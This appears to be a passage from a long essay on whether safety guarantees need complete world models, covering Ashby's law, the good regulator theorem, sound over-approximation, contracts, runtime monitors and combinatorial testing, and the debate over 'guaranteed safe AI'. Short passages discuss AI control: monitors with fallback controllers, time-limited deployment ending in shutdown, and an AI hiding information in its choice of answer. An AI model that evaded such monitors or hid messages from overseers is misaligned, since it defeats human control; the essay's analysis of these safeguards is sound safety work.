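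It also depends on a condition that often fails, that different disturbances would lead to different outcomes if the regulator did nothing to distinguish them. If the walls are so thick that no draught affects the temperature, the ward's temperature stays constant without any heater settings. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, a reference entry on Ashby's law, calls this buffering and gives the example of a bacterium looking for food and avoiding poisons. The bacterium has only two actions, increasing or decreasing its random movement, but these are normally enough for it to cope with many different dangers and opportunities.

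### What the good regulator theorem proves

The newer result has a title that sounds much closer to step 4. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, considered a regulator that responds to the state of a system, where the state and the response together determine an outcome. They called a regulator optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcomes as low as possible. Entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are:

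H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

where p(z) is the probability of outcome z. They proved that the simplest optimal regulator always gives the same response to the same state.

To see why, suppose that in one state the regulator sometimes chooses a response leading to outcome A and sometimes one leading to outcome B. Overall, A happens 60% of the time and B 40%, for an entropy of 0.97 bits. If the regulator chose A more often in that state, so that the overall split became 70 to 30, the entropy would fall to 0.88 bits, so the original regulator was not optimal. An optimal regulator must therefore produce a single outcome in each state. If several responses would produce that outcome, the simplest regulator always uses the same one.

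By "model", Conant and Ashby mean only that the regulator's responses are a function of the system's states. The function can be trivial: in the ward with thick walls, a heater that is always off is an optimal regulator and counts as a model of the draughts. The definition of success is also odd, since a ward always at 5 °C has the same entropy as one always at 20 °C. Conant and Ashby say that some optimal regulators are not models, although those are unnecessarily complex. *a straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* reports that people still debate whether the paper shows what its title claims. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends the result to outcomes that depend partly on chance.

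One of Conant and Ashby's own examples counts against step 4. A cow's brain has a centre that makes the body produce more heat whenever the blood cools, whatever the reason. They consider this kind of control inferior because the blood has to cool a little before the centre responds, so some variation always remains. That criticism is fair if the aim is a perfectly constant temperature, but a cow can survive small variations without knowing what is cooling it. The method does have limits, since a cow can only produce so much heat.

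John Wentworth repaired the theorem by giving "model" a stronger meaning. For example, a nurse might test a patient's blood and leave a note for the next nurse, who never sees the results and learns only later what decision is needed. If the only possible decision is whether to stop the drug pump, the note can be a single word. But if the next nurse might have to accept or refuse a bet on any drug level at any odds, the note has to contain the probability of each level given the test results.

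Wentworth's theorem has four conditions. The information must arrive in stages, so that someone has to keep the early part until the decision. The note must allow the best possible decisions and contain no more information than they require. The possible decisions must also be varied enough that any two different sets of probabilities would require different choices in at least one of them. Under these conditions, the note is equivalent to the probabilities. If two test results gave different probabilities but the same note, the next nurse would get some decision wrong. If they gave the same probabilities but different notes, the notes would contain information that no decision needs.

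This supports the claim that an agent facing many different tasks needs a model, but the model has to cover only what the tasks depend on, which here is the drug level. The theorem also concerns the best possible decisions, whereas guaranteeing that the pump never gives an overdose requires only safe ones. The note needs to contain less information when it has to support fewer decisions.

Researchers in artificial life have built many systems that perform tasks with no apparent model. This led Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) to prove, in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, that whenever an agent can perform a regulation task, an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment. This can be true even if the agent's designer never wrote down a model, let alone one of the whole system.

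### Modellers inside the world

Step 5 claims that no modeller inside the world can hold a model of everything. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant explored this problem in their work on "embedded agency". An embedded agent is part of the world it is trying to understand and smaller than that world, unlike someone playing a video game, who is outside the game and might in principle know all of it. A complete model of the world would also have to include the agent, and therefore the model itself.

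An agent with 10 bits of memory has 1,024 possible memory states, while a world of 20 bits has 1,048,576 possible states. Each memory state has to stand for 1,024 world states on average, so the agent cannot tell them all apart. However, this limits what the agent can know about the world's state more than what it can know about the world's rules. The rules of the Game of Life, for example, fit in two sentences but apply to a grid of any size.

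David Wolpert proved a more general limit in "Physical Limits of Inference" (2008). He defined an inference device as anything that someone can set up to address a question and that then gives a yes-or-no answer, which covers forecasting as well as measuring and remembering. He showed that if two such devices can be set up independently, they can't both be able to answer every yes-or-no question about each other's answers. In the proof, the first device must give the same answer as the second, while the second must give the opposite answer to the first, so they can't both succeed. The proof doesn't depend on the laws of physics or on how fast the devices can calculate.

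So step 5 is true if "a model of everything" means one that could answer every question exactly. Wolpert's theorem still allows a device to answer many particular questions correctly. The questions that the devices in the proof cannot answer correctly are about the devices' own answers, which is close to the problem Merton noticed with public predictions. A device that predicts the level of a drug in someone's blood need not answer any such question.

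People who can't model the whole world still have to make decisions. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the statistician Leonard Savage thought it ridiculous to demand that people choose a single plan for their whole lives in light of every possible state of the world. Instead, they use what he called small worlds, simplified descriptions that ignore most distinctions.

His example is a cook who has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth that may be rotten. The cook can add it to the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. Suppose the sixth egg has a 10% chance of being rotten, a rotten egg ruins everything in the bowl, and washing the saucer is as bad as losing a fifth of an egg. On average, using the bowl is worth 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 eggs, using the saucer is worth 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 5 − 0.2 = 5.7 eggs, and throwing the egg away is worth 5.

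Using the saucer is better by 0.3 of an egg. The cook has ignored almost everything in the world, including the weather and the price of eggs, but an omission matters to the decision only if it changes this comparison by more than 0.3. A bet can therefore still be right despite many omissions that would make an exact prediction wrong. Savage thought it unlikely that a badly chosen small world would deceive people, but he could not find a usable test for telling a good one from a bad one, so step 3 applies to bets too. He took the lack of a test as a reason for caution.

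### Why bridges stand

An obvious objection, which Omohundro made against Dickson, is that the argument proves too much. Engineers have never had a model of everything, but people who cross bridges and board aircraft have good reason to expect to survive. There are about five million bridges in the world, and some have lasted for centuries.

Bridges are a counterexample to step 6 if it means that nobody can ever reasonably rely on a model, but not if it means that nobody has an unconditional proof that a bridge will stand. Engineers have no such proof, but they do have calculations, safety margins and a long record, which together make it very likely that a bridge is safe to cross.

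Defenders of the argument can reply that the record includes many failures, and that engineers used those failures to correct their models. The designers of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State treated the wind as a steady sideways push. In November 1940, four months after the bridge opened, a wind of about 65 km/h set its deck twisting. The twisting changed the wind's force on the deck, which made the twisting worse, until the bridge collapsed. Engineers have since tested models of long bridges in wind tunnels. They also make structures much stronger than the calculations require, partly to cover effects they can't calculate.

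This reply is right about where the confidence comes from, but it abandons step 4. Engineers improved their models by adding the particular interactions that had caused failures, without ever needing to add everything. The reply does show that the record of bridges is weak support for trusting a model of something new, especially if people might not survive the first failure. The record also provides little evidence about deliberate attack, because design rules that work for engineers who want a bridge to stand might not stop someone from designing one that follows every rule and still falls down.

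Engineers who learn from a failure can also leave older structures unprotected. After a freighter hit the Sunshine Skyway Bridge in Florida in 1980 and brought down part of it, American engineers wrote rules for protecting new bridges against ships. The Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore had opened three years earlier. In 2024 a container ship lost power and hit one of the bridge's piers, and the bridge collapsed, killing six people.

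## Guarantees from partial models

A model can leave things out and still support a guarantee, provided something limits how the omitted things can affect the ones it includes. For example, the designers of the Baltimore bridge did not need to model every ship that might one day enter the harbour. Piers that could withstand the hardest blow any ship could deliver, or a barrier that kept ships away, could have protected the bridge from a container ship that did not exist when it opened.

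### Weak links between rooms

Herbert Simon explained in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) why people can often understand a large system piece by piece. He imagined a building whose outer walls let no heat through. Good but imperfect insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At first the temperature varies widely from cubicle to cubicle. After a few hours it is about the same throughout each room but still differs between rooms. After a few days it is almost the same throughout the building.

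Suppose the temperature difference between two cubicles in the same room halves every hour, while the difference between two rooms shrinks by 1% an hour. After seven hours, less than 1% of the difference between the cubicles remains, compared with 93% of the difference between the rooms. From then on, one thermometer in each room is enough to describe the building's temperatures.

Simon called such systems nearly decomposable. Each part behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and in the long run depends on them only through some aggregate, such as the average temperature of the room next door. He admitted that very few conceivable systems have this structure, but argued that it is common in nature and society. For example, forces within molecules are generally stronger than forces between them, and people in an office deal mostly with their own department. He called the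 general idea that most things are only weakly connected with most other things the "empty world hypothesis".

Simon knew of exceptions, such as the strong links between household consumption and most other sectors of an economy. He also conceded that his evidence might be biased, because systems without this structure may escape our observation and understanding. That concession matters because unforeseen side effects often travel along links that nobody had noticed.

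A weak link can also have a large effect. *Simon on complexity* (2013) raises nonlinear causes as a problem for near-decomposability. In the building, if one room is at 67 °C and has a sprinkler that opens at 68 °C, the little heat that seeps through the wall can set off the sprinkler and flood the room. Near-decomposability therefore gives a reason to expect that a model of one part will be approximately right, but a guarantee also needs a limit on the error and a check that nothing drastic can happen within that limit.

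### A tank that never overflows

Imagine a water tank that loses a tenth of its water every hour, while a pump adds 2 cm. Let x be the depth in centimetres and x′ the depth an hour later. Let d stand for everything the model omits, such as rain, evaporation and leaks:

x′ = 0.9x + 2 + d

Suppose d always lies between −1 and 1, and the water in the tank starts between 10 and 30 cm deep. An hour later it can be at most 0.9 × 30 + 2 + 1 = 30 cm deep, and at least 0.9 × 10 + 2 − 1 = 10 cm deep. The depth is still in the same range, so the same calculation covers every later hour. If the tank overflows at 35 cm, this proves that it never will. The proof doesn't depend on what d is, what causes it or whether it follows a pattern. It holds even if a saboteur chooses d, as long as d stays between −1 and 1.

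This sound over-approximation also allows many things that will probably never happen, such as alternating hours of rain and drought for ever.

Suppose a broken drain next door empties into the tank and keeps d at 2. The depth tends towards 40 cm, because 0.9 × 40 + 2 + 2 = 40, and a tank that starts at 30 cm overflows in the seventh hour. Every line of the proof is still valid, but the guarantee is false because d no longer stays within the bound that the proof assumed.

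The bound on d does not have to be exact. If d can be anything from −D to D, the depth can approach 20 + 10D cm, so a tank that overflows at 35 cm is safe for any D up to 1.5. An engineer who is not quite sure of ±1 therefore has some room for error. A bound of ±10 would be much easier to believe, but it proves only that the depth stays below 120 cm, which does not rule out an overflow.

### Running a program on ranges

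In 1977, Patrick and Radhia Cousot turned this kind of reasoning into abstract interpretation, a general method for checking programs. A program may have too many possible inputs to try them all. An analyser can instead run the program on ranges of values, using rules that never leave out a possible result.

The ranges may never settle. If the tank's level starts between 10 and 20 cm, the analyser's upper limit rises to 21, then 21.9, then 22.71, approaching 30 without reaching it. The analyser can avoid this by widening, which means jumping to a larger range and checking that the level cannot leave it. An upper limit of 35 works because 0.9 × 35 + 3 = 34.5, which is still within the range.

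Ranges also lose information. Suppose a program copies x into y and then subtracts y from x. The answer is always 0, but an analyser that tracks only the range of each variable, here 10 to 30, must allow for any result from −20 to 20. It may then warn about an error that cannot happen. An analyser that also tracks how pairs of variables are related can avoid this false alarm, but it requires more computation.

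Because of Rice's theorem, no refinement will remove every false alarm for every program. Cousot's *Abstract Interpretation* explains that any automatic tool for checking nontrivial properties of program behaviour must sometimes run forever, miss real errors or give false alarms. Ordinary debugging misses errors because it checks only some of the possible runs. For particular kinds of program, though, engineers have built sound tools that give very few or no false alarms, and companies use them.

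Cousot also warns that a check can be sound on a model but unsound on the system the model represents. This is a smaller problem for software than for most other systems. A programming language's definition specifies what each instruction does, so the designer of an analyser can prove that its ranges include every possible value. Rain has no such definition, so the evidence for a bound on d has to come from measurements, physics or the tank's construction.

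### Parts that rely on one another

In a system with many parts, much of what one part's model omits is the behaviour of the other parts. Assume–guarantee reasoning deals with this by giving each part a contract that guarantees certain properties of its outputs as long as its inputs stay within set limits.

*Compositional Reasoning for Architectural Models* (2016), a presentation by the aerospace company Rockwell Collins, contains a small example. For inputs below 20, part A's output is less than twice its input, and part B's output is less than its input plus 15. Part C adds two inputs. Under the contract for the whole system, the output must stay below 50 whenever the input is below 10.

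Suppose A and B both receive the system's input and pass their outputs to C. Then A's output is below 20, B's is below 25, and the total is below 45, so the system meets its contract. This proof does not depend on how A and B work inside, so an engineer could replace A with any other part that meets the same contract, without redoing the rest. But the wiring matters, because if B received A's output instead, its input would still be below 20, but the total could approach 55.

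Contracts can still give a guarantee when two parts affect each other, though the reasoning can look circular. Suppose the tank's water comes from a second tank of the same size instead of a pump, and each tank sends a tenth of its water to the other every hour. As long as the second tank is between 10 and 30 cm deep, it sends between 1 and 3 cm, which is 2 + d with d between −1 and 1. So the first tank stays in range if the second does, and the second stays in range if the first does. These two claims alone don't prove that either tank stays in range. But both tanks start in range, and if both are in range now, both will be in range an hour from now, so both stay in range.

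A contract also gives later engineers something definite to check when they change the system. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) makes this point about formal methods in general, arguing that verification "does not eliminate partial understanding; it disciplines it". This fairly describes what contracts do for influences that somebody has written down, but they don't protect against influences that no contract includes.

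### When the bound itself is uncertain

Engineers may have good evidence that d usually stays within ±1 but no reason to think it always will. They could assign a probability to d leaving that range, but their evidence may not justify a single figure. Imprecise probability lets them use a set of probabilities and rely only on conclusions that hold for all of them.

Suppose the engineers know only that the chance of d leaving its range in any given hour is at most 1 in 1,000. The chance that this happens in the next 24 hours is then at most 24 × 0.001, or 2.4%, even if the hours when d leaves its range come in clusters. The tank therefore has at least a 97.6% chance of not overflowing that day. Over 1,000 hours, the same calculation gives an upper limit of 100%, which provides no guarantee.

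Short time horizons can therefore make a guarantee much easier to obtain. Some researchers have proposed deploying AI systems for a limited period, after which the systems shut down unless someone verifies them again. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a mathematical reason for planning only a short way ahead. It argues that a model can predict well and still be unsafe for planning, because it may rank a worse plan above a better one. It then derives a planning horizon within which a relaxed version of safety, with a small tolerance, is certain to hold. A series of short guarantees gives long-term safety only if there is a safe way to stop the system between them.

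### Ammann's defence and the charge of emptiness

In 2025, Nora Ammann used over-approximation to answer Dickson and other critics of formal verification for AI. She is one of the researchers behind "guaranteed safe AI", a proposal to check an AI system's outputs against a world model and a safety specification before they take effect. The critics doubted that anyone could make the world model good enough.

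Ammann agreed that no model represents the world perfectly, but replied that a model only needs to be sound, not exact. For the same reason, the modeller does not need complete data about the starting state. She added that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that hers at least makes them explicit, so others can inspect them.

The tank example shows that Ammann is right about the logic, but that she still has to supply a believable bound on whatever the model omits.

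Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who has maintained a widely used software-testing tool, doubts that anyone can supply one where it matters. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he says that the proposal only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world closely enough. He would rather researchers spent the time asking directly what could go wrong. Responding to Ammann, he called it "risible" to claim that sound over-approximations could be feasible without being vacuous. A vacuous bound is true but useless, like the 120 cm limit on a 35 cm tank. In an open domain, almost anything might affect the outcome, and a model that allows for all of it may rule out very little.

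He also complained that advocates cite well-understood, closed domains to argue that the approach is feasible, but cite the dangers of powerful AI to argue that it is important. He acknowledged that these were often different advocates.

Ammann herself had excluded several open domains. She does not expect the approach to produce safe chatbots, because natural language is so open that a formal definition of safety seems intractable. She thinks it is poorly suited to problems that depend on what particular people do, unless their differences average out in a large population. She also excludes domains dominated by chaos. This is slightly too strict, because a chaotic system can still stay within limits, as the chaotic insect population did when it never outgrew its habitat, but such limits are often too loose to be useful. Her better candidates include electricity grids and supply chains,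 which people already understand well enough to model.

With these exclusions, the disagreement is mostly about how valuable guarantees in the remaining domains would be. Ammann expects many narrow guarantees to add up to wide protection, especially if they make critical infrastructure hard to attack. Hatfield-Dodds welcomes verified software but says it is no substitute for work on the safety of AI systems themselves. He is more convincing about open domains, where nobody has produced a bound that is both believable and useful. His objection is weaker for grids, because engineers can measure many of the disturbances and physical laws limit them.

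A bet may provide some evidence about the cases in between. Hatfield-Dodds staked $10,000 against $1,000 from a co-author of the proposal. He wins if, at the end of 2026, nobody has made at least three copies of a mechanical lock whose design comes with a proof that it cannot be picked. The co-author wins if, by the end of 2027, experts have made credible attempts to pick such a lock and failed. A lock is much simpler than an electricity grid, but the proof still needs a bound on everything a clever person might do to it. Other commenters pointed out that picking is hard to define, and one raised the case of a robot arm that takes the key from its owner's pocket. The bettors agreed to let an arbiter settle any disputes.

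### Judging a DNA sequence

The two sides also argued about machines that synthesise DNA. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that such machines "would not operate without a proof of safety" and that AI systems for biochemical design would produce only designs provably safe for humans.

Dickson replied in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that the only way to predict precisely how a new virus will affect someone is to simulate the virus and the person's whole body over several years. Hatfield-Dodds said the proposal required something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, when biologists still don't know what much of the genetic material in the human body does.

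According to Ammann, the simulation would be necessary only for a precise prediction, such as how many times the patient will cough. She argued that checking whether any of a virus's proteins could help it get into a human cell is enough to guarantee that it will not infect people. If none could, the virus would pass. The check would also raise false alarms, rejecting some useful sequences, including some gene therapies.

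This is a good answer to the claim that only a whole-body simulation would be enough. But Ammann's check covers one route to harm, a virus entering human cells, while Tegmark and Omohundro had promised safety for humans. Dickson's article mentions another route, inserting a sequence directly into the DNA of a person's cells. A crop disease could also cause a famine without infecting anyone. Covering these routes would take further checks and some reason to believe that no other route had been missed. Even for viral entry, the check is sound only if biologists can put reliable limits on how proteins interact, including proteins never seen before.

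Omohundro defended a narrower version, in which a biosafety board, for example, would draw up a list of permitted sequences and the proof would show only that the machine makes nothing else. He said that he and Tegmark had not meant a system that works out for itself which sequences are safe. The narrower design is much better for unknown dangers, because nobody would have to foresee how an unlisted sequence might do harm. The board would still have to judge the permitted sequences by ordinary scientific evidence, and researchers would have to wait for its approval before making anything new.

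One commenter accused Dickson of attacking a stronger proposal than the real one, and quoted the narrower example of synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. *Provably safe systems* gives that example, but it also calls for designs that are "provably safe for humans". Neither a list of permitted sequences nor a list of forbidden ones can support such a broad claim, so Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds had reason to object to it.

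### Isolation and the burst tyre

A list of permitted sequences limits what can pass from a computer to the outside world, and engineers use a similar idea inside computers to limit what can pass between programs. Two programs with flawless contracts can still interfere with each other on a shared machine, because one may overwrite the other's memory, take all the processor's time or garble its messages on a shared line. Rushby points out that the programs cannot prevent this themselves, so the architecture they run on has to enforce the separation, which he calls partitioning.

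Partitioning addresses the problem that adding a component C could invalidate a proof about A and B. The proof still holds if C can affect A and B only through channels that their contracts mention. Rushby, in *Compositional Certification*, says that partitioning helps to "make the world safe for compositional reasoning". Rushby (2001), in *Modular Certification*, proposed using assume–guarantee reasoning so that regulators could largely approve a software component in advance, and manufacturers could then use it in several different aircraft.

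However, components can also affect each other through the plant, the engineers' word for the physical equipment that the computers control. In Rushby's example, a Concorde taking off from Paris in July 2000 ran over a strip of metal, which burst a tyre. A piece of the tyre hit the wing and a fuel tank ruptured. The fuel caught fire and the aircraft crashed, killing all 109 people on board and four on the ground.

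In normal use, a tyre affects the rest of an aircraft through the load on the wheels and the heat it gives off. An engineer listing those interfaces would have no reason to include a piece of rubber hitting a fuel tank, and separating the computers' memory would not stop it. Rushby notes that much certification work concerns hazards like this, and that anticipating the hazards one part poses to another is hard without knowing a lot about both. This limits how much work a contract can save, because whoever writes a tyre's contract has to know about the fuel tank.

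Once engineers knew about the route, they could restrict it. They lined Concorde's tanks with Kevlar and fitted tougher tyres.

An AI system without an internet connection can still affect the world through the people who read its answers. One critic asked Ammann how anyone could construct a sound over-approximation of human psychology. Her article suggests avoiding the need for one by accepting an answer only with a proof that it is correct and that no other answer is. The system can then only give that answer or decline, so it can hide at most one bit of information in its choice, whatever it is trying to do. But many useful requests, such as one for a business plan, have no single correct answer.

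### Watching the assumptions

A monitor can sometimes detect an influence that nobody anticipated, because it measures the effect, whatever the cause. Anyone who measures the tank's depth every hour can calculate d as x′ − 0.9x − 2. If the depth rises from 30 to 31 cm, d must have been 2, so the assumption behind the proof is false. If d stays at 2, the tank will not overflow for at least another five hours, which leaves time to switch off the pump. Once the pump is off, the rule becomes x′ = 0.9x + d, and the depth falls towards 20 cm.

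The fallback also needs a bound on d, but a weaker one. With the pump off, the tank is safe as long as d never exceeds 3.5.

For unexpected behaviour on known channels, Rushby recommends monitoring the assumptions and treating a component as failed if it violates them. *Runtime Assurance for Complex Autonomy* describes an aerospace version in which the monitor's checks come from assume–guarantee contracts. That work began with the Simplex framework of the 1990s and 2000s, in which an advanced controller runs the system and a simpler, more conservative one is ready to take over.

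Ammann favours a variant that checks, a couple of steps ahead, whether the system will still be in a state from which the simple controller can recover. If it will not be, the simple controller takes over at once. This removes the need to prove that the advanced controller is always safe. *When World Models Lie* (2026) proposes a more gradual response, which is to estimate a world model's errors from observations during use and correct the safety calculation for them. Without a correction, the calculation may be too cautious or, more dangerously, overconfident in unsafe conditions.

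Hatfield-Dodds thinks monitoring is an excellent idea, but says it would be pointless if people believed they had a guarantee. That is true of an unconditional guarantee, but the guarantee for the tank is conditional, and monitoring the depth can show whether the condition still holds.

Monitoring works only if the sensors measure the right thing, the warning comes in time and the system has a safe state to return to. A pump can reach a safe state by stopping. Before the Concorde crash, an air traffic controller warned the crew of flames behind the aircraft, but it was already going too fast to stop on the runway.

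## How the number of interactions grows with size

Concorde had thousands of parts, so an engineer looking for dangerous pairs, such as the tyre and the fuel tank, would have had millions to consider. A system of n parts contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 20 parts make 190 pairs. The same 20 parts make 1,140 triples and 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 subsets of all sizes. A system of 40 parts has about four times as many pairs, nine times as many triples and a million times as many subsets.

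Most of these groups may never matter. In the nearly decomposable systems that Simon described, each part has strong links to only a few others. If each of 20 parts interacts with four others, the system has 40 links instead of the 190 possible, and a system of 40 such parts has 80. But even with few links, the number of possible states of the whole system grows much faster than the number of parts.

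### State explosion

A system of n parts, each with k possible states, has kⁿ possible states overall. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Lei and Kacker, 2008) describes a control system with 20 sensors, each with 10 possible readings. Testing all 10²⁰ combinations at a thousand per second would take about three billion years, or about 30 billion with one more sensor.

State explosion is the rapid growth in the number of states a system can reach as the system gets larger. It is the main obstacle for model checkers, programs that explore every state a model can reach and look for one that breaks the specification. The first model checkers, in the early 1980s, listed the states one at a time. Researchers have since found several ways to avoid listing them individually.

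Symbolic methods store a description of a set of states instead of listing every state. For example, 524,288 of the possible settings of 20 switches have an even number of switches on. A program can recognize these settings by reading the switches in turn and tracking only whether the number on so far is odd or even. A binary decision diagram represents this procedure as a flow chart, with 39 decision points in this example. In 1990, Jerry Burch, Edmund Clarke and colleagues reported using such diagrams to check models with more than 10²⁰ states.

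The savings depend on the problem, and often on the order in which the program reads the variables. A program can check whether two 10-digit binary numbers are equal by comparing them digit by digit and storing only whether they have matched so far. If it reads the whole first number before the second, it has to store which of 1,024 possible numbers it read. Randal Bryant proved that no order keeps the diagram small for the middle digits of a product.

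Symmetry reduces the number of cases to check when parts are interchangeable. Twenty identical pumps, each off, running or broken, have about 3.5 billion joint states. If all that matters is how many pumps are in each condition, there are only 231 cases. The reduction is smaller when the pumps differ, for instance because one cools the others.

Composition checks each part separately, using contracts like those for the water tanks, so the numbers of states add instead of multiplying. Twenty parts with 1,000 states each have 10⁶⁰ joint states, but only 20,000 states when checked one part at a time. This requires someone to find contracts that each part can meet and that together imply the result for the whole system.

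None of these methods works on every system. Deciding whether a system of interacting finite parts can reach a bad state is PSPACE-complete, so a fast general method would also give a fast method for every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Few computer scientists believe such a method exists. This result concerns the worst case, though, and the systems engineers build are usually easier to check.

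### How many conditions a failure needs

If a control system failed only when all 20 sensors had particular readings, engineers would have almost no chance of finding the fault by testing. If it failed whenever two of them had particular readings, a few hundred tests might be enough. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) investigated which kind of fault is more typical, using 329 error reports from the development of a large NASA system for storing scientific data. They recorded how many conditions had to hold together to trigger each failure. For example, a failure that occurs only when a microwave oven is on high power and its timer is set to 20 minutes would count as having two conditions.

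They compared the results with earlier counts for medical devices, a web browser and a web server. Other studies later added network security software and part of an aircraft collision-avoidance system, for which researchers had planted the faults deliberately. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010), in a longer guide also called *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, give the percentage of failures that needed no more than a given number of conditions:

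| System | 1 condition | Up to 2 | Up to 3 | Up to 4 | Up to 5 | Up to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66 | 97 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| NASA database | 68 | 93 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Network security | 17 | 62 | 87 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Collision avoidance | not reported | 53 | 74 | 89 | 100 | 100 |
| Browser | 29 | 76 | 95 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
| Server | 42 | 70 | 89 | 96 | 96 | 100 |

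No failure in the systems first studied needed a combination of more than six conditions. SBA Research (2019) reports the same maximum after adding further systems, including the MySQL database. The conflict between the two telephone features that both responded to a busy line would count as a two-condition failure.

One plausible reason that software fails in simple ways is that programmers rarely write complicated conditions. Kuhn and colleagues looked at 7,685 decision points in the software of several airborne systems. About 74% depended on a single variable and 94% on one or two, although one depended on 19. This explanation gives no reason to expect ecosystems or economies to fail in simple ways, since programmers don't write them.

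The evidence also comes mostly from failures that somebody noticed and understood. Only 109 of the 342 medical recalls contained enough information to count the conditions. A failure that needs ten conditions would happen rarely, and an engineer who could not reproduce it might never identify all ten. *The Relationship between Software Bug Type and Number of Factors Involved* suggests that the bugs hardest to reproduce tend to involve more factors.

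### Testing every small combination

Each test of 20 sensors sets all of them at once, so it tries 190 pairs of readings. A covering array uses this to include every combination of values for any t factors in a small set of tests. For three switches, four tests cover every pair of settings: one with all the switches off, and one for each of the three ways of having exactly two on. For any two switches, the four tests include off-off, off-on, on-off and on-on.

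The saving grows with the number of factors. Suppose we want to cover every setting of every three switches out of 20. There are 1,140 × 8 = 9,120 such settings. A random test has a one in eight chance of including any particular one, so N random tests miss, on average,

9,120 × (7/8)ᴺ

of them. This falls below 1 when N reaches 69. If the average number missed is below 1, at least one set of 69 tests must miss none. For 40 switches there are 79,040 settings, but the same calculation gives 85 tests. Doubling the number of switches therefore adds only 16 tests. In general, for n factors with v values each, the number of tests grows in proportion to vᵗ log n.

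Good algorithms need far fewer tests than this estimate, which assumes the tests are chosen at random. Kuhn and colleagues cover every combination of settings for any three of 34 switches in 33 tests, while testing every combination of all 34 would take about 17 billion.

The number of tests needed grows exponentially with the number of factors in each combination. For 20 factors with five values each, a tool that Kuhn and colleagues used needed 444 tests to cover every three-way combination of values and 3,019 to cover every four-way combination. With 30 factors, covering every four-way combination took only 3,749 tests.

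Someone also has to know the right output for each test. For the collision-avoidance software, a model checker worked out the answers from a formal specification, and 17,000 tests then ran in a few minutes. These tests catch departures from the specification but would miss a harmful side effect that the specification allows.

### When the rule holds and when it fails

In *Test them all, is it worth it?* (2017), Halin, Nuttinck and colleagues tested all 26,256 valid combinations of options in JHipster, a program that generates web applications. Testing every combination avoided the bias towards failures that people happen to report. The tests occupied 80 machines for four nights, and more than a third of the combinations failed. Six interactions, five between two options and one among four, explained 99.1% of the failures.

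A covering array of 41 tests for pairs found five of the six. An array of 126 tests for triples found all six, including the group of four, which it happened to contain. The 12 combinations that JHipster's developers routinely tested revealed none. This is good evidence that even failures nobody has selected can involve few factors, at least when they stop an application from being built or started.

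*An Evaluation of Monte Carlo-Based Hyper-Heuristic for Interaction Testing* (2020) reports an experiment with faults planted in 37 programs that help control trains. Tests of large enough combinations were expected to detect over 90% of the faults, but tests covering every group of four inputs detected only 61% on average, compared with 52% for tests covering every pair. According to the paper, these programs depend on when each input arrives as well as on its value. A test that sets every input once may miss a fault that appears only after a signal has stayed on for five seconds.

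Planted faults may differ from natural ones, so the 61% is not directly comparable with the figures in the table. But Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo had already warned that covering small combinations may work less well for software that depends on sequences of events. When order matters, the number of possibilities again becomes enormous, since 20 events can happen in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ different orders.

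A more basic limit is that a covering array combines only the factors that someone has listed. A specialist interviewed in the Dr. Dobb's article *Conversations* says testers have to identify the factors and their possible values before the method can be effective. Nobody had thought to add the Moon to the list of echoes at Thule, although doing so would have required very few extra tests because the number of tests grows so slowly.

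### Failures too rare to test for

Finding faults is easier than showing that hardly any remain. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system, such as an aircraft's flight controls, that must have at most a one in a billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission. A system at that limit fails on average once in 10¹⁰ hours, or about 1.1 million years. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, engineers would wait 114 years on average for the first failure, and one failure is too few for a reliable estimate of the failure rate.

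A shorter test provides very little evidence of reliability. If the system were a thousand times less reliable than it should be, ten copies running for a year would still have a 99% chance of showing no failure.

Engineers have tried to avoid this problem by fixing faults as they find them and extrapolating the improvement. Butler and Finelli applied this method to a program whose chance of failing on each input fell from 98% to 0.08% as testers removed bugs. If the trend continued, the program would be reliable enough after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

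Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the majority decide. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two of the three fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, far more versions failed together than independence would predict. The versions shared no code or wiring, but programmers tend to find the same things difficult, so their mistakes were linked in a way the calculation had omitted.

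Butler and Finelli make an exception for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, it needs only 1.3 years of testing. For fast systems, their argument is hard to refute as long as the evidence comes from running the software and watching for failures. Bev Littlewood similarly concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the levels of reliability anyone can scientifically justify are "relatively modest".

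The same arithmetic limits what covering arrays can prove. If no fault involved more than six factors, testing every combination of values for every group of six would be as good as testing everything, at least for software with a few discrete inputs and no dependence on timing. NIST, the American standards institute, reports that this six-factor limit has held in thousands of failure reports. But even if they were a random sample, 3,000 reports without an exception would be compatible with an exception rate of one in a thousand. That record is a good reason to use covering arrays, but it cannot support a claim that the rate is one in a billion.

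Proof does not need such long tests, but it needs a model that someone can analyse. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, recommend designing systems to make such a model possible. They argue that an accurate reliability analysis is feasible only if few components interact and their interactions are simple.

### Normal accidents

The number of conditions needed to trigger a failure does not limit how far the damage spreads. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo recount how a single condition on the American warship USS Yorktown, a zero in one database field, caused a division by zero that crashed the local network and disabled the whole ship.

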